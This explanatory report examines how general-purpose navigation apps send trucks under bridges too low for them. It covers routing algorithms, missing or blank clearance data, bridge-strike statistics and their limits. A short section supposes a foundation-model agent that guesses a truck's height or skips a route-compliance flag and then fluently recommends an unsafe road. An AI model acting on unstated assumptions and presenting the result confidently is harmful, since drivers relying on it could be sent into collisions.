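# Missing operational constraints in general-purpose AI tools used in specialised physical settings

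## How can a tool that works for most people fail in a specialised setting?

A free navigation app designed for cars also gives truck drivers a sound route on most trips. But a car fits under practically every bridge on a public road, while a typical American tractor-trailer is 13 feet 6 inches high. If the quickest way to a warehouse passes under a railway bridge with 11 feet 8 inches of headroom, the app will give a route that works for almost all its users, but the truck will be 22 inches too tall for the bridge.

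A navigation app of this sort is a general-purpose tool, made for a broad public rather than for one trade or type of equipment. The headroom is an operational constraint, meaning a physical, legal or procedural limit that decides whether an action is safe or permitted in a given setting. A tool's deployment context is the equipment, place, people and rules involved when someone actually uses it. The tool can fail when this context contains a constraint that the tool lacks. The best-documented result is the bridge strike, a collision between a vehicle and a bridge. In a survey for the National Academies' *Prevention and Mitigation of Bridge and Tunnel Strikes* (2025), five US states each reported an average of more than 200 bridge strikes a year from 2019 to 2021, though not all of these involved a vehicle that was too tall.

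### How a router picks a road

A routing program stores the road network as a graph. Junctions are nodes, the stretches of road between them are edges, and each edge carries a cost, usually the expected travel time. The best route is the chain of edges with the lowest total. For a path P whose edges e have travel times t(e), the program looks for the P that minimises

T(P) = Σ t(e), summed over the edges e in P.

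The textbook way to find the fastest route is an algorithm Edsger Dijkstra published in 1959. The program gives the starting node a time of zero and every other node a time of infinity. It then picks the node with the smallest time that is not yet final, makes that time final, and updates the time of any neighbour that can be reached sooner through that node. It repeats this until the destination's time is final. Commercial routers use faster variants that compute parts of the answer in advance, but they solve the same problem.

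The basic route search does not consider vehicle height. Routing programs add it through a vehicle profile, which lists the height, weight, length and cargo used to exclude roads. If the vehicle has height h and a road segment, or edge, e has clearance c(e), the program deletes every edge where c(e) is no greater than h. It does the same for weight limits and cargo bans, then runs the search on the remaining roads. Some programs instead keep the edge and attach a heavy penalty to it, so the route can still include a forbidden road when every alternative is worse.

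A small invented network shows what can go wrong. The truck is at a depot, A, and must reach a warehouse, D. Two junctions, B and C, lie between them.

| Road | Travel time | Overhead |
|---|---|---|
| A–B | 4 minutes | nothing |
| A–C | 6 minutes | nothing |
| B–C | 3 minutes | nothing |
| B–D | 5 minutes | bridge, 11 ft 8 in |
| C–D | 8 minutes | nothing |

In the first case, the car app has no height field. The search starts at A, from which B is four minutes away and C is six. B's time is smaller, so the program makes it final. Going through B, it takes nine minutes to reach the warehouse at D and seven to reach C, which is no improvement on six. The program checks C next. Reaching the warehouse through C would take 14 minutes, so the program keeps the nine-minute route. It returns A–B–D, and the truck hits the bridge.

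Suppose the driver now uses a program made for trucks, with a height of 13 feet 6 inches in the profile, but nobody has entered the clearance of B–D. The program deletes any road whose clearance is no greater than the truck's height, but for B–D it has no number to compare. In SQL, the standard language for querying databases, a comparison with an empty value is neither true nor false, so a rule that deletes a road only when the condition is true keeps B–D. Unless the programmer wrote a special case for blanks, the search runs on the full network and returns A–B–D again. This is arguably worse than before, because the screen now presents it as a truck route.

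When the program has both the clearance and the truck's height, it compares 11 feet 8 inches with 13 feet 6 inches and removes B–D. The shortest times to B and C are still four and six minutes, but the warehouse can now be reached only through C, in 14 minutes. The truck takes five minutes longer than a car would, but it arrives without damage.

### Treating the unknown as absent

The run without a height field and the run with a blank clearance ended on the same road because the program used a permissive default, treating an unknown limit as no limit. In 1978 the computer scientist Raymond Reiter named the logical form of this default the closed-world assumption, under which anything the database neither records nor implies counts as false. If it does not follow from the database that a road has a limit this truck exceeds, the program concludes that the road has no such limit.

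People routinely and rightly infer that something does not exist because it is not listed. A passenger who finds no 3 a.m. departure in a train timetable can safely conclude that there is none, because the railway lists all its trains. The same inference is unsafe for low bridges because no comparable list of them exists.

The closed-world assumption is permissive here only because map databases list prohibitions. If the database instead listed roads measured as high enough for a 13-foot-6 truck, the same rule would exclude B–D while its clearance was blank. It would also exclude every other unmeasured road, including the many with nothing overhead, and the truck might have no route out of the depot. Stopping or asking when it was safe and useful to proceed is over-abstention, and drivers would probably not tolerate much of it. A program can also keep "unknown" as a third value, so that a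 blank clearance counts as neither safe nor unsafe. In the example, it would then offer a nine-minute route under a bridge of unknown height and a 14-minute route with no bridge, and most drivers could choose between them.

Adding fields until none is missing does not work, because nobody can list all the preconditions of an action. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, explained this in the late 1970s and called it the qualification problem. To cross a river by rowboat, for example, a person needs oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other. The boat must also not leak, and the list of conditions continues without any natural end.

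Truck routing shows how the list of constraints grows. When the trucking magazine CCJ asked suppliers what their products take into account, Rand McNally named weight, length, width, height, axles and load contents, and HERE Technologies added crosswinds and the risk of grounding. According to Google's *Large vehicle routing overview*, the company's truck router covers several classes of hazardous cargo but not radioactive material. Few people designing a height field would have thought of packed snow and ice, but these can reduce headroom enough in winter that Indiana posts many bridge clearances two or three inches low, according to the National Academies.

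McCarthy's own remedy was a form of default reasoning, in which the reasoner assumes that the boat is normal unless something on record suggests otherwise, and withdraws the conclusion if such a fact arrives. On this view, a permissive default is not mere carelessness, since anyone who acts has to disregard most of what could go wrong. The default fails for the truck because the makers of the car app based their idea of what is normal on cars.

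### Five kinds of gap

The worked network can produce the same bad route in five different ways, each needing its own repair.

| Kind of gap | Change to the worked network | Route returned |
|---|---|---|
| No field for the constraint | The program has nowhere to put a height | A–B–D, 9 minutes |
| Blank value | The clearance of B–D is empty | A–B–D, 9 minutes |
| Wrong or stale value | The database gives B–D as 13 ft 8 in, a one-digit slip | A–B–D, 9 minutes |
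| Equipment not described | The driver enters no height and the program assumes a car | A–B–D, 9 minutes |
| Constraint held but not applied | Both numbers are on file, but roadworks close C–D and the program relaxes the limit to find any route at all | A–B–D, 9 minutes, perhaps with a warning |

The right-hand column hardly changes, which causes much of the difficulty. A driver looking at the nine-minute line on the screen cannot tell whether a gap produced it, or which one.

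The oldest complaint is that the tool has no field for a constraint that matters in the specialised setting. US officials warned in *Department of Transportation Promotes Safe Use of GPS in Commercial Trucks* (2013) that a navigation unit from an electronics shop may lack the programming to show low bridges. Some years later, three senators wrote to Google, Apple and Waze about the same omission in phone apps. Their letter, which Schumer's office published in *Schumer Launches Major Push to Prevent Bridge Strikes* with figures up to 2019, in effect proposed a new field that would let users indicate that they are driving a commercial vehicle, so that the app could alert them to restrictions. Without a field for height, even a careful driver who knows the truck's exact height cannot enter it.

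Weight limits can also be missing from navigation products made for trucks. CCJ reported on two historic bridges that collapsed under tractor-trailers, one in Westphalia, Missouri, with a five-ton limit and one in Yell County, Arkansas, with a six-ton limit. The Missouri truck was carrying 40,000 pounds of animal feed. Both drivers were following GPS directions, although the limits were posted at the roadside. When the magazine asked map suppliers about the bridges, Rand McNally had weight restrictions on file and Trimble listed both bridges as closed. TomTom, which sells a truck navigator with a weight setting, found no restriction for either and asked for the restrictions to be added. One supplier's database can therefore lack a limit that a competitor's has, though CCJ did not report which device either driver used, so the case does not show that TomTom's missing data caused the collapses.

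A recorded value can become outdated. Resurfacing the road under a bridge raises the road and reduces the headroom. Until someone measures again, every database with the old figure overstates the headroom, which is dangerous for tall vehicles. Wisconsin's signing policy includes new checks after resurfacing for this reason.

A truck route can also be wrong because the driver entered the wrong vehicle dimensions. In a 1980 study by Galer, which the National Academies summarise, only 12 percent of drivers estimated their vehicle's height correctly, and 27 percent came within 76 millimetres, about three inches. The figure is old, and a driver whose cab displays the height will do better. But height is still hard to measure on flatbed trailers, where it depends on the load, because a measuring stick works poorly on irregular shapes and cheap, accurate alternatives are scarce. Software can require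 an entry, as Google's does for truck requests, but it cannot check the entry against the truck. Even a rounding error of less than a millimetre can change the route. A common US trailer width is 8 feet 6 inches, or 2,590.8 millimetres. In *Generate large vehicle routes & ETAs*, Google tells developers to round down to 2,590, because entering 2,591 would make the trailer legally oversize and produce a needlessly restrictive route.

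The same guide describes a case where the tool has a constraint but does not apply it. When Google's service can find no route that respects every restriction on file, it returns a "best effort" route that may cross restricted roads, and sets a field named routeRestrictionsPartiallyIgnored to true. Google tells developers to check this field first. But the response includes only the fields that the developer requests, and Google treats an absent flag as meaning that the route is believed to comply. This is the closed-world assumption again, applied to the response. Google's sample response for a 13-foot-6 truck signals a compliant route with an empty pair of brackets. A developer who forgets to request the flag therefore sees the same thing for a route under a low bridge as for a safe one, even though the service had the bridge's clearance.

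### How good are the clearance records?

Adding a field helps only if someone can fill it in. The National Academies list incomplete and inaccurate clearance information among the causes of bridge strikes, and the condition of US records supports this.

The obvious national source of bridge clearances is the National Bridge Inventory (NBI), a federal database of more than 600,000 bridges that states, federal agencies and tribal governments update every year. But the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), which publishes it, warns in *Download NBI ASCII files* that NBI data "should not be used for route clearance purposes". Inspectors generally visit a bridge every 24 months, so its listed clearance may be out of date. The National Academies also cite earlier research that found missing, erroneous or contradictory entries. They suggest, plausibly, that states have little incentive to record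 clearances accurately because clearance has little weight in the formula that ranks bridges for repair money.

A deeper flaw is that the inventory gives one overall clearance per bridge. Under an arch or a sloping truss, headroom differs from lane to lane. The Skagit River bridge in Washington State had less headroom over the right lane than over the left. In 2013 an oversize truck moved to the right as another truck passed it, struck the support beams and brought the bridge down. A driver cannot learn about such differences from a single figure. Listing the lowest clearance rules out trucks that could cross safely in another lane, while listing a higher one means that a truck that appears to fit could hit the bridge.

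The National Academies study made two small comparisons between the NBI and state records. For 17 of 20 randomly chosen bridges in Wisconsin, the two sources agreed to within a tenth of a percent; the state's system had no clearance recorded for the other three. In Indiana, the national figure was higher than the state's for at least 27 of 40 bridges. (The study's text has this the wrong way round, but its table is clear.) About half of the differences were less than an inch. However, one bridge had a clearance of 14.31 feet in the national database and 13.99 in Indiana's, so a permitted load 14 feet 2 inches high would pass the check and hit the beam. At another bridge, the national figure was more than two feet lower than the state's, which would send trucks on an unnecessary detour. Sixty bridges from two states are too few to give a national error rate, but they suggest that the worst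 mismatches are not rare.

Most states publish bridge clearances online, many on interactive maps, although not all make clear whether the number is the measured height or the tallest vehicle permitted. Indiana goes further by measuring more than 2,100 bridges lane by lane, and Washington and Idaho publish figures for individual lanes. In a statewide Texas programme covering 4,448 bridge decks, the surveying firm SAM planned its drives around individual lanes and used vehicle-mounted lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. SAM's *3C TxDOT 2002 Bridge Clearance Program Statewide* (2025) gives the scanner's range accuracy as better than a hundredth of a foot. But in the National Academies survey, which drew 25 valid responses, no responding state reported giving lane-by-lane clearances to carriers and drivers as a resource. The respondents included Indiana but not Washington or Idaho.

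The same clearance figure can represent different actual heights, even when bridges are measured carefully. Eleven states in the survey post signs three inches below the clearance they measured. Iowa accepts a tolerance of three inches in its data, while a consultant for Indiana describes a one-inch standard. A company that builds a map from road signs in one state and survey data in the next will have three-inch jumps in it, even if nobody made a mistake. Those three inches matter a good deal to the 13-foot-6 truck at a bridge of 13 feet 8, though not at one of 11 feet 8.

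The last miles of a delivery are another weak spot because they often run on local roads, where procedures for measuring clearances and posting signs may be less robust than on the state system. Gaps in the national data will also take time to fill. States are moving to a new federal format, and FHWA's *SNBI Data Validation Logic* permits empty values in 2026 and 2027 for items that the previous guide did not cover. Minimum clearance was in the previous guide, so most of the new blanks should be in other items, but software that reads the files will still have to treat an empty cell as unknown rather than as zero or unlimited.

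### Truck routing in consumer map apps in late 2026

None of the three phone apps whose makers the senators wrote to is known to offer truck routing to ordinary users. Google has come closest. On 17 August 2026 it released Large Vehicle Routing, which avoids roads unsuitable for a vehicle's height, weight, length, width, axle count or hazardous cargo. Carrier Atlas' *Google Maps launches truck routing that knows bridge heights and weight limits* (2026) notes that the service is a component for developers to use in their own products, not a free app. Google's announcement, *Introducing Large Vehicle Routing*, acknowledges that routing designed around standard cars typically leaves out the factors that affect large vehicles.

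Google's truck routing service covers the contiguous 48 states, with an experimental version in Japan, and is open to only a limited set of customers. In its overview, Google tells drivers not to rely solely on the routes for safety or legality, and lists low bridges among the hazards they may still meet. Google is therefore not claiming to have closed the data gaps.

In August, nobody outside Google knew whether the feature would come to the consumer app, according to Interia's *Rewolucja w Mapach Google. Kierowcy czekali na to latami* (2026). CCJ's *Google adds large vehicle routing capability for trucking fleets* (2026) reports that most consumer apps, including Google Maps, do not account for low clearances.

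By November, version 26.45.00 of the Google Maps Android app contained text for a trailer mode that Google had not switched on, as 石井 (2026) found in *通れない理由！Google マップ「トレーラー」向けナビゲーション開発進む【アプリ解析】*. An earlier version had a single message, that a road was not drivable with the user's trailer. The newer text gives the reason (height, weight, length, width or a combination) when the map holds a restriction, and has a different message, "No trailer data on part of route", when it holds nothing. Google's developers have therefore drafted the third value, "unknown", that the closed-world assumption leaves out. But unreleased text may never reach users, and trailers towed by cars are not tractor-trailers.

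Later that month, some motorcyclists noticed a motorcycle icon in Google Maps on Android Auto, the system that shows phone apps on a vehicle's screen. *Motorcyclists spot Google Maps on Android Auto showing routes for two-wheeled vehicles* (McNeal, 2026) notes that the platform had until then defaulted to car routes whatever the user was driving. It lacked a description of the user's equipment, in this case the vehicle.

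The evidence for Apple Maps is thinner. In *Apple Maps option to indicate you're driving a truck and it's height/weight* (2024), a post on Apple's support forum, someone driving a rental truck from North Carolina to Boston said the app routed them onto New York parkways that ban trucks because of low bridges, and asked for height and weight fields. MacRumors' *iOS 27* says Apple Maps got fewer changes in 2026 than some other Apple apps and highlights more detailed aerial imagery, which is weak evidence that Apple did not add a truck mode. The only evidence for Waze is the senators' old letter and CCJ's general remark about consumer apps.

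Garmin, Rand McNally, TomTom and others make truck-specific navigation. The senators observed that the phone versions often need a subscription, and that people who use a free app in their own car turn to the same app when they rent a truck. They wrote that every September in Boston, students in rented moving vans end up on Storrow Drive, where the overpasses are too low for the vans. Someone who rents a van for one weekend is unlikely to buy a truck navigator for it, so the least experienced drivers tend not to have one.

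### From routers to agents

Anyone can read the list of a router's fields and see that height is not among them. Newer general-purpose tools, such as foundation-model agents, have no such list. A foundation-model agent is a large general model, trained on a broad range of text and often images, that plans and acts through software tools or machines. Map apps are already moving towards this kind of tool. The help pages for Google Maps now include a section on generative AI, with an entry on taking actions with third parties through a feature named Ask Maps.

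The missing field is barely a problem for such an agent, because a user can type "I'm in a truck, 13 foot 6" and the model can process it, but other gaps become more serious. Suppose a user writes only that the delivery has to reach the warehouse by noon and that the rental truck is loaded. If the agent calls Google's truck service, it must set the travel mode to truck, supply a height that the user never gave, and request the flag that marks a route as non-compliant. If it doesn't set the travel mode, it gets a car route. If it guesses the wrong height, it gets a route for a different truck, and if it doesn't request the flag, it gets no warning. Any of these errors could lead to a fluent message recommending the nine-minute road. The model's training data may well include the fact that rental trucks hit low bridges, but only tests of its behaviour can show whether it applies that fact when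 nobody has mentioned a bridge.

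## What do bridge-strike records show, and what can they not show?

Bridge-strike records show that vehicles hit bridges thousands of times a year. But they rarely include the directions the driver was following, so they cannot show which strikes happened because a car navigation app sent a truck under a bridge that was too low for it.

### Railway bridges in Britain

Network Rail, which owns and runs most of Britain's railway infrastructure, publishes a count of bridge strikes every year. Its *Mind the height* (2026) reports 1,706 for 2025/26, up from 1,666 and 1,532 in the two years before.

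| Year (April to March) | Strikes | Train delays | Cost | What the cost covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023/24 | 1,532 | about 150,000 minutes | about £20m | delays, cancellations and repairs |
| 2024/25 | 1,666 | 186,384 minutes | about £12m | delays and cancellations |
| 2025/26 | 1,706 | 185,319 minutes | about £13.25m | delays, cancellations and repairs |

The count covers only railway bridges. Some carry a railway over a road, where the danger is a vehicle too tall to pass underneath. Others carry a road over a railway, where height is rarely the problem and a vehicle is more likely to hit the parapet. A graph in Network Rail's *The risk of bridge strikes* separates the two types, but the annual totals combine them.

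The type of vehicle is also uncertain. Network Rail's *Bridge bashes hit passengers with over 100 days in rail delays* (2024) attributes all 1,532 strikes of 2023/24 to heavy goods vehicles, while Network Rail (2025) refers to vehicles in general. The broader wording is probably more accurate, because one of the most frequently hit bridges, at Stonea in Cambridgeshire, has a signed height of two metres, which is too low even for many delivery vans.

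In late 2024 Network Rail's safety director saw a general downward trend. Strikes then rose two years in a row, although the latest total is still below those for 2019/20 (1,825) and 2021/22 (1,864). If strikes happen independently of one another, a yearly count near 1,700 has a standard deviation of about 41 (the square root of the count). The difference between two such years has a standard deviation of about 58, so the latest rise of 40 could easily be chance. The rise of 134 the year before is harder to attribute to chance, but the totals alone cannot show whether driving, freight traffic or reporting changed.

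The costs are even harder to compare. They appeared to fall from £20m to £12m in a year when delays rose, but the second figure leaves out repairs, which explains at least part of the drop. The latest figure includes repairs again and is still a third lower than the 2023/24 figure. A few bad strikes may account for much of the difference. One strike at Harlaxton Road in Grantham did £423,000 of damage and caused 59 hours of delays, whereas Stonea's 17 strikes in 2023/24 caused 35 minutes of delay in total.

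### The American figure of 14,500 crashes

From 2012 to 2021, the United States had an average of about 14,500 bridge crashes a year, with 220 deaths and 4,700 injuries, according to the National Academies' *Bridge and Tunnel Strikes* (2025), a guide for highway agencies and trucking companies. The annual number of crashes ranged from roughly 11,000 to 18,000.

The 220 deaths include those from every crash whose first harmful event was a collision with a bridge pier or support, a bridge rail or parapet, or the overhead structure. A car that skids on ice and hits a parapet is included. Only the last category fits the 13-foot-6 truck under the low bridge. According to the National Academies guide, the most common collisions are those in which vehicles crossing the bridge hit railings or other structures, and the most catastrophic are collisions with supports. Many of the 220 deaths probably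 had nothing to do with headroom.

Gov1's *Trucks vs. Bridges* reports a much lower national figure from an informal survey by a working group of state highway officials. The group found at least 3,000 strikes from 2008 to 2018, or fewer than 300 a year. That must be far too low, because not every state tracks bridge strikes and Missouri alone recorded 1,691 from 2005 to 2008. The two national figures differ by a factor of about fifty, and neither is a usable estimate of how often trucks hit bridges that are too low for them.

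American cost figures are patchy too. Texas spent an average of $6.7 million a year on repairs over three years. For Virginia, the guide gives about $4 million a year, but its companion research report, also from the National Academies, gives about $4 million since January 2018. Both cite the same 2019 article, so if the second figure is correct, the annual cost was between $2 million and $4 million. Of the 19 state agencies that answered the report's survey question about repair costs, 13 kept no record of them, so nobody can calculate a national total.

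### How reporting practice changes the count

Bridge-strike counts from Missouri and Louisiana do not show which state's trucks hit bridges more often. Missouri recorded 1,691 strikes and Louisiana 40 in the same four years, but Missouri reported every strike, whatever the damage, while Louisiana reported only those that did serious damage, as the National Academies explain in their literature review. Yet it was Louisiana, not Missouri, that regarded bridge strikes as a serious problem.

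Counts can differ almost as much within one state. In the National Academies survey, the Indiana Criminal Justice Institute reported an average of 681 bridge strikes a year for 2019 to 2021, and the Indiana transport department reported 40. The institute uses police crash reports, while the department has a separate system for tracking damage to state property and recovering the cost. Indiana is one of the five states with more than 200 strikes a year only if the institute's figure is used.

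New York has at least three figures:

- Hodge and Promisel (2010), in *Bridge Strike Mitigation in the New York City Region*, cite more than 1,600 strikes over about 15 years from 1993, or a little over 100 a year.
- Agrawal, an engineer at the City College of New York, found close to 200 a year in a study that focused on overheight commercial vehicles.
- The state transport department's answers to the National Academies survey average 319 a year for 2019 to 2021.

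In date order these figures suggest that strikes tripled, but there is no evidence that the three sources counted the same thing.

Many strikes never reach a database. Of the 25 respondents to the state survey, 18 thought that strikes were under-reported, and the most common estimate was that unreported strikes equalled 10 to 49 percent of the reported number. Michigan's transport department often learns of a strike only at the next routine inspection. District inspectors in Arkansas hear of strikes by word of mouth. Britain's count of railway bridge strikes is probably more complete, because bridges carry a plate with a telephone number and engineers examine the bridge after every reported strike. Network Rail is also testing cameras and impact sensors at Harlaxton Road. If more bridges get such sensors, the count could rise without any increase in strikes.

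### Where New York's 81 percent comes from

The largest figure linking satellite navigation to bridge strikes comes from New York. In October 2009 the state's governor proposed that truck drivers who used GPS should have to use a truck version. Skip Carrier, a spokesman for the state transport department, said the state knew from a state police study that GPS was the primary factor in bridge strikes. According to Carrier's account in Fuetsch's *N.Y. Seeks to Require Truck-Specific GPS Following Several Collisions With Bridges*, the police went through accident records in which officers had asked drivers why the truck was on the parkway. In 81 percent of the incidents, the driver said the GPS device had routed him that way.

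Hodge, of New York City's transport department, and Promisel, a state police sergeant, described the same kind of questioning a few months later. Their slides list the sources of directions as GPS, the MapQuest website, a dispatcher, handwritten instructions and a person on the street. The 81 percent figure therefore measures where drivers said they got their directions, and is weaker evidence about what caused the strikes.

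Drivers who hit parkway bridges had a reason to blame the device, because trucks have never been allowed on the parkways and every entrance has a sign prohibiting them. But a car router would send a vehicle along a parkway whenever that was quickest, which Hodge and Promisel list as one of the lessons of their work. Many of the drivers were probably telling the truth about the directions, even if they had also driven past a sign.

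A bigger limitation is that the question concerned parkways. Any truck that hits a parkway bridge is already on a road closed to it, so a routing error or a deliberate violation has nearly always come first. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Strikes on Low Clearance Bridges by Over-Height Trucks in New York State* (2013), most of the state's overheight strikes happen on parkways or other local roads closed to trucks, and vehicles hit a single bridge in Rye Brook more than 100 times in ten years. But Hodge and Promisel also name the rail bridges of Buffalo as a problem area. A truck there may be on a road open to trucks but carrying too high a load, and directions may matter less. The 81 percent figure therefore should not be applied to all of New York, let alone the whole country.

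### The 2013 industry survey

The American Transportation Research Institute (ATRI), the trucking industry's non-profit research organisation, surveyed drivers and trucking companies, whether or not they had ever had a crash. ATRI's *Drivers and Carriers Asked to Weigh in on Navigation Systems* (2012) invited them to fill in a questionnaire on its website, and ATRI also surveyed some in person. The 677 drivers and 169 companies that answered were therefore largely volunteers rather than a random sample.

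In *Assessing the use of navigation systems in the trucking industry*, Park and Fender report that 54 percent of the drivers who used navigation had a system made for trucks, while 31 percent had one made for cars. Only 2 percent of all the drivers, about 14 people, said they had ever had a crash they believed was caused by navigation. Park and Fender suggest that the rate of such crashes may be negligible.

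The 2 percent figure may be too low, because a driver can lose his job over a bridge strike, and drivers who had left the trade were unlikely to answer the survey. But the figure covers crashes of every kind, so the share who blamed navigation for a bridge strike could be smaller. Only about 14 drivers blamed navigation for a crash, too few for the survey to reliably compare the crash records of drivers who used car systems and drivers who used truck systems.

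On average, carriers said their drivers reported four navigation-related crashes a year across the whole fleet, but the carriers believed navigation was to blame for only two. If half of the New York drivers' reports blaming GPS were also wrong, the 81 percent would fall to about 40 percent. However, carriers that allow or supply navigation devices are not neutral judges, and about half of the carriers allowed them and about half supplied them.

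A third number seems to contradict the 2 percent. The National Academies cite a 2014 journal article by Park and Fender for the finding that 33 percent of carriers described situations in which they believed GPS errors had contributed to crashes. But a carrier can say yes if any one of its drivers has had such a crash. If each driver independently has a 2 percent chance, the probability that at least one of 20 drivers has had one is

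1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33.

A fleet of 20 is only an example, and the carriers varied in size. The calculation shows that an event can be rare for any one driver but familiar to a company.

### Why 81 percent and 2 percent can both be right

The police looked at trucks that had hit bridges, while ATRI looked at drivers in general. Suppose that 250 of 10,000 drivers hit a bridge at some point in their careers (the 250 is invented for illustration) and that 81 percent of them blame navigation. That makes about 203 drivers, or 2 percent of the 10,000. Navigation could therefore play a part in most bridge strikes even though very few drivers ever have a strike they blame on it.

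Neither percentage shows how much navigation changes the risk. That requires exposure data, meaning a record of how much driving people do with and without it. Let u be the share of truck trips in an area that use satellite navigation, and s the share of strikes that happen on those trips. Let r₁ be the strike rate per trip with navigation and r₀ the rate without it. Out of N trips, those with navigation produce uNr₁ strikes and the others produce (1 − u)Nr₀. Dividing the first by the second gives s/(1 − s), and rearranging gives

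r₁/r₀ = [s/(1 − s)] ÷ [u/(1 − u)].

If s is 81 percent, the result depends entirely on u:

| Share of trips that use navigation | Strike rate with navigation, compared with the rate without |
|---|---|
| 31% | 9.5 times as high |
| 50% | 4.3 times as high |
| 81% | the same |
| 90% | about half |

Nobody appears to have measured u for the trucks near New York's parkways in 2009, and the 31 percent from the ATRI survey cannot be used in its place. That figure is the share of navigation users who had a car system, while the police figure covers any GPS device. The survey also relied on volunteers from across the industry, who may differ from the drivers passing through Westchester County.

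Even knowing the right value of u would not settle the question, because drivers who use navigation differ from those who don't. A member of New York's bridge-strike committee told Fuetsch that most of the accidents involved drivers from out of state. These drivers are less likely to know which roads are closed to trucks and more likely to need directions.

Bridge strikes can be more common on trips with navigation even if navigation causes none of them. In a hypothetical example, local drivers make 800,000 truck trips and use navigation on 10 percent of them, while drivers who don't know the area make 200,000 trips and use it on 90 percent. Local drivers hit a bridge once in 10,000 trips and unfamiliar drivers 20 times in 10,000, with or without navigation. Of the 480 strikes that result, 368 (77 percent) happen on trips with navigation, and the strike rate with navigation is more than nine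 times the rate without it. To avoid attributing this difference to navigation, a study would have to compare unfamiliar drivers who use navigation with unfamiliar drivers who don't.

It would also have to specify what the driver would have used instead of GPS. That might have been MapQuest or directions from a passer-by, neither of which would have accounted for the truck's height. For a trucking company, comparing a car app with a truck navigator is more useful, but the New York figure does not distinguish between them.

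### Other causes of strikes

Trucks were hitting bridges long before most of them carried satellite navigation. In Maryland, overheight collisions rose by 81 percent between 1995 and 2000, according to research that the National Academies cite. (New York's matching figure is a coincidence.) The cause was something other than phone apps, and may have been a change in how collisions were reported.

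Drivers' ignorance of their vehicle's height is an old explanation for bridge strikes. Galer's 1980 study found that few drivers could estimate the height correctly and that drivers misunderstood low-bridge signs. In a 2004 British study, Martin and Mitchell identified three main causes: drivers not knowing the height of their vehicle or cargo, a lack of alternative routes combined with poor planning by hauliers, and poor signs. More recently, 32 percent of drivers admitted to Network Rail that they had set off without knowing their vehicle's height, and 56 percent did not consider low bridges when planning a journey.

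Loads are another common cause of strikes. About two-thirds of the strikes on bridges run by National Highways, which manages England's motorways and main roads, involve vehicles carrying loads on open trailers. Agrawal lists badly stored equipment among the causes in New York, along with drivers who ignore posted signs and trucks that use parkways illegally. A crane arm or dump bed can also rise during the journey. Even a perfect truck router would then use the wrong height, because nobody had entered the new one.

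The National Academies asked both state officials and carriers how likely various causes were. The table gives the number who answered "very likely".

| Possible cause | State and local officials | Carriers |
|---|---|---|
| Driver does not know the height of the cargo | 14 of 22 | 4 of 9 |
| Badly loaded equipment on the trailer | 13 of 22 | 4 of 9 |
| Load shifts or equipment fails on the way | 10 of 22 | 1 of 9 |
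| Driver does not recognise or understand the signs | 6 of 21 | 2 of 9 |
| Driver relies on non-commercial GPS without height limits | 5 of 20 | 5 of 9 |
| Poor warning at or near the bridge | 2 of 22 | 3 of 9 |
| Wrong lane under a bridge whose clearance varies | 1 of 21 | 6 of 9 |
| Snow or other weather raises the road surface | 1 of 22 | 5 of 9 |

These are opinions, and each group tends to blame what the other controls. The officials, mostly bridge engineers and inspectors, blame the driver and the load. The carriers put more weight on lanes, weather and warnings. Seven of the eight carriers who answered another question in the National Academies survey said their drivers always know the height of their cargo, which is hard to reconcile with Network Rail's 32 percent. With only nine carriers, one changed answer moves a result by 11 percentage points, so the 5 of 9 who blame car GPS are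 very weak evidence. The officials' lower rating of GPS is not much stronger evidence, since bridge inspectors see the damaged beam but not the driver's phone.

Foreign agencies give a similar answer to that of the American officials. For *Countermeasures for Preventing Bridge and Tunnel Strikes from Oversized Vehicles*, Carrasco, Cempel and colleagues (2026) visited agencies in Britain, Ireland and the Netherlands for the US government, and agencies in all three countries named driver behaviour as the leading cause. That category could include following a navigation app made for cars. The study also identifies truck navigation as a common problem, and notes that even a system with truck restrictions may not have the height of that day's load.

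Several causes can contribute to the same strike. A driver may follow a car navigation app towards a low bridge, not know the truck's height and then miss the warning sign, and correcting any one of these might have prevented the collision. The percentages of strikes linked to each cause can therefore add up to far more than 100. Even if GPS played a part in 81 percent of the parkway strikes, other causes may have contributed to those strikes as well as to the remaining 19 percent.

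### What the literature lacks

A 2025 National Academies review found no available studies of inaccurate GPS information as a factor in bridge strikes, or of the role of permit and escort rules. ATRI had announced in 2013 that it would compare routes from navigation systems with known truck routes and restrictions, but the review cites no such comparison.

Official crash data reveal little about why trucks end up at the bridges they hit. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucks and buses, has no crash statistics on the use of navigation systems. Its 2014 guidance said only that the available information "suggests that some drivers may have used" systems meant for cars. The National Academies guide illustrates what crash data do contain with a table of "contributing factors" for one region of Maine. The three factors are the absence of traffic control,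 a rural setting and a level road, which describe where a truck hit a bridge but not why it was there.

The guide's statistical models have the same weakness. They identify bridge and road features associated with more strikes, which helps in deciding where to inspect first, but the guide warns against treating these features as causes. For instance, wider bridge decks are associated with more strikes by vehicles crossing the bridge, although more room at the sides should make a collision less likely. The modellers could link only some crashes to a particular bridge, and data on how many trucks and oversize vehicles pass each bridge may be limited.

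Adding a "GPS" box to the police form would help only a little, because a tick would not show which of the five kinds of gap led to the route. To find that out, an investigator would need the device's settings, the route it gave and the map data it held at the time.

The National Academies suggest two reasons for the lack of studies. Drivers with oversize loads may not rely on navigation to avoid bridges. And when a truck of legal height hits a bridge with 13 feet 6 inches of clearance or less, GPS use may raise questions of liability. The second reason seems stronger for ordinary trucks. In Britain, Network Rail always tries to recover the full cost of repairs and delays from the driver and the operator, and neither has much to gain by keeping evidence that the truck was following a car app.

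## Why do people follow a tool that does not fit their situation?

Drivers often pass a sign stating the limit missing from their navigation. Signs at the two historic bridges that collapsed under trucks gave the weight limits, and a sign at every entrance to New York's parkways bans trucks. These drivers could have seen the constraint and still followed the tool.

### The "Death by GPS" study

In *Understanding “Death by GPS”* (2017), Lin, Kuehl and colleagues made the first systematic study of serious incidents linked to satellite navigation. They contacted police departments and national safety agencies and found that nobody kept a database of them. They therefore borrowed a method from public health, where researchers use newspapers to study rare events that no register covers, such as collisions between cars and wheelchairs.

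They searched the news database LexisNexis for English-language articles published from 2010 onwards, refining their keywords as they went. About 41 percent of the results were relevant, a total of 408 articles. Two researchers read all 408 and removed opinion columns and second accounts of the same event. That left 158 incidents, each with one article.

Two coders trained in both geography and computer science then classified the incidents. They drew up a codebook from ten articles and separately coded the same 40 articles to check their agreement. Cohen's kappa for the technological cause was 0.79, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. They divided the remaining articles between them, leaving a code blank when an article gave too little information.

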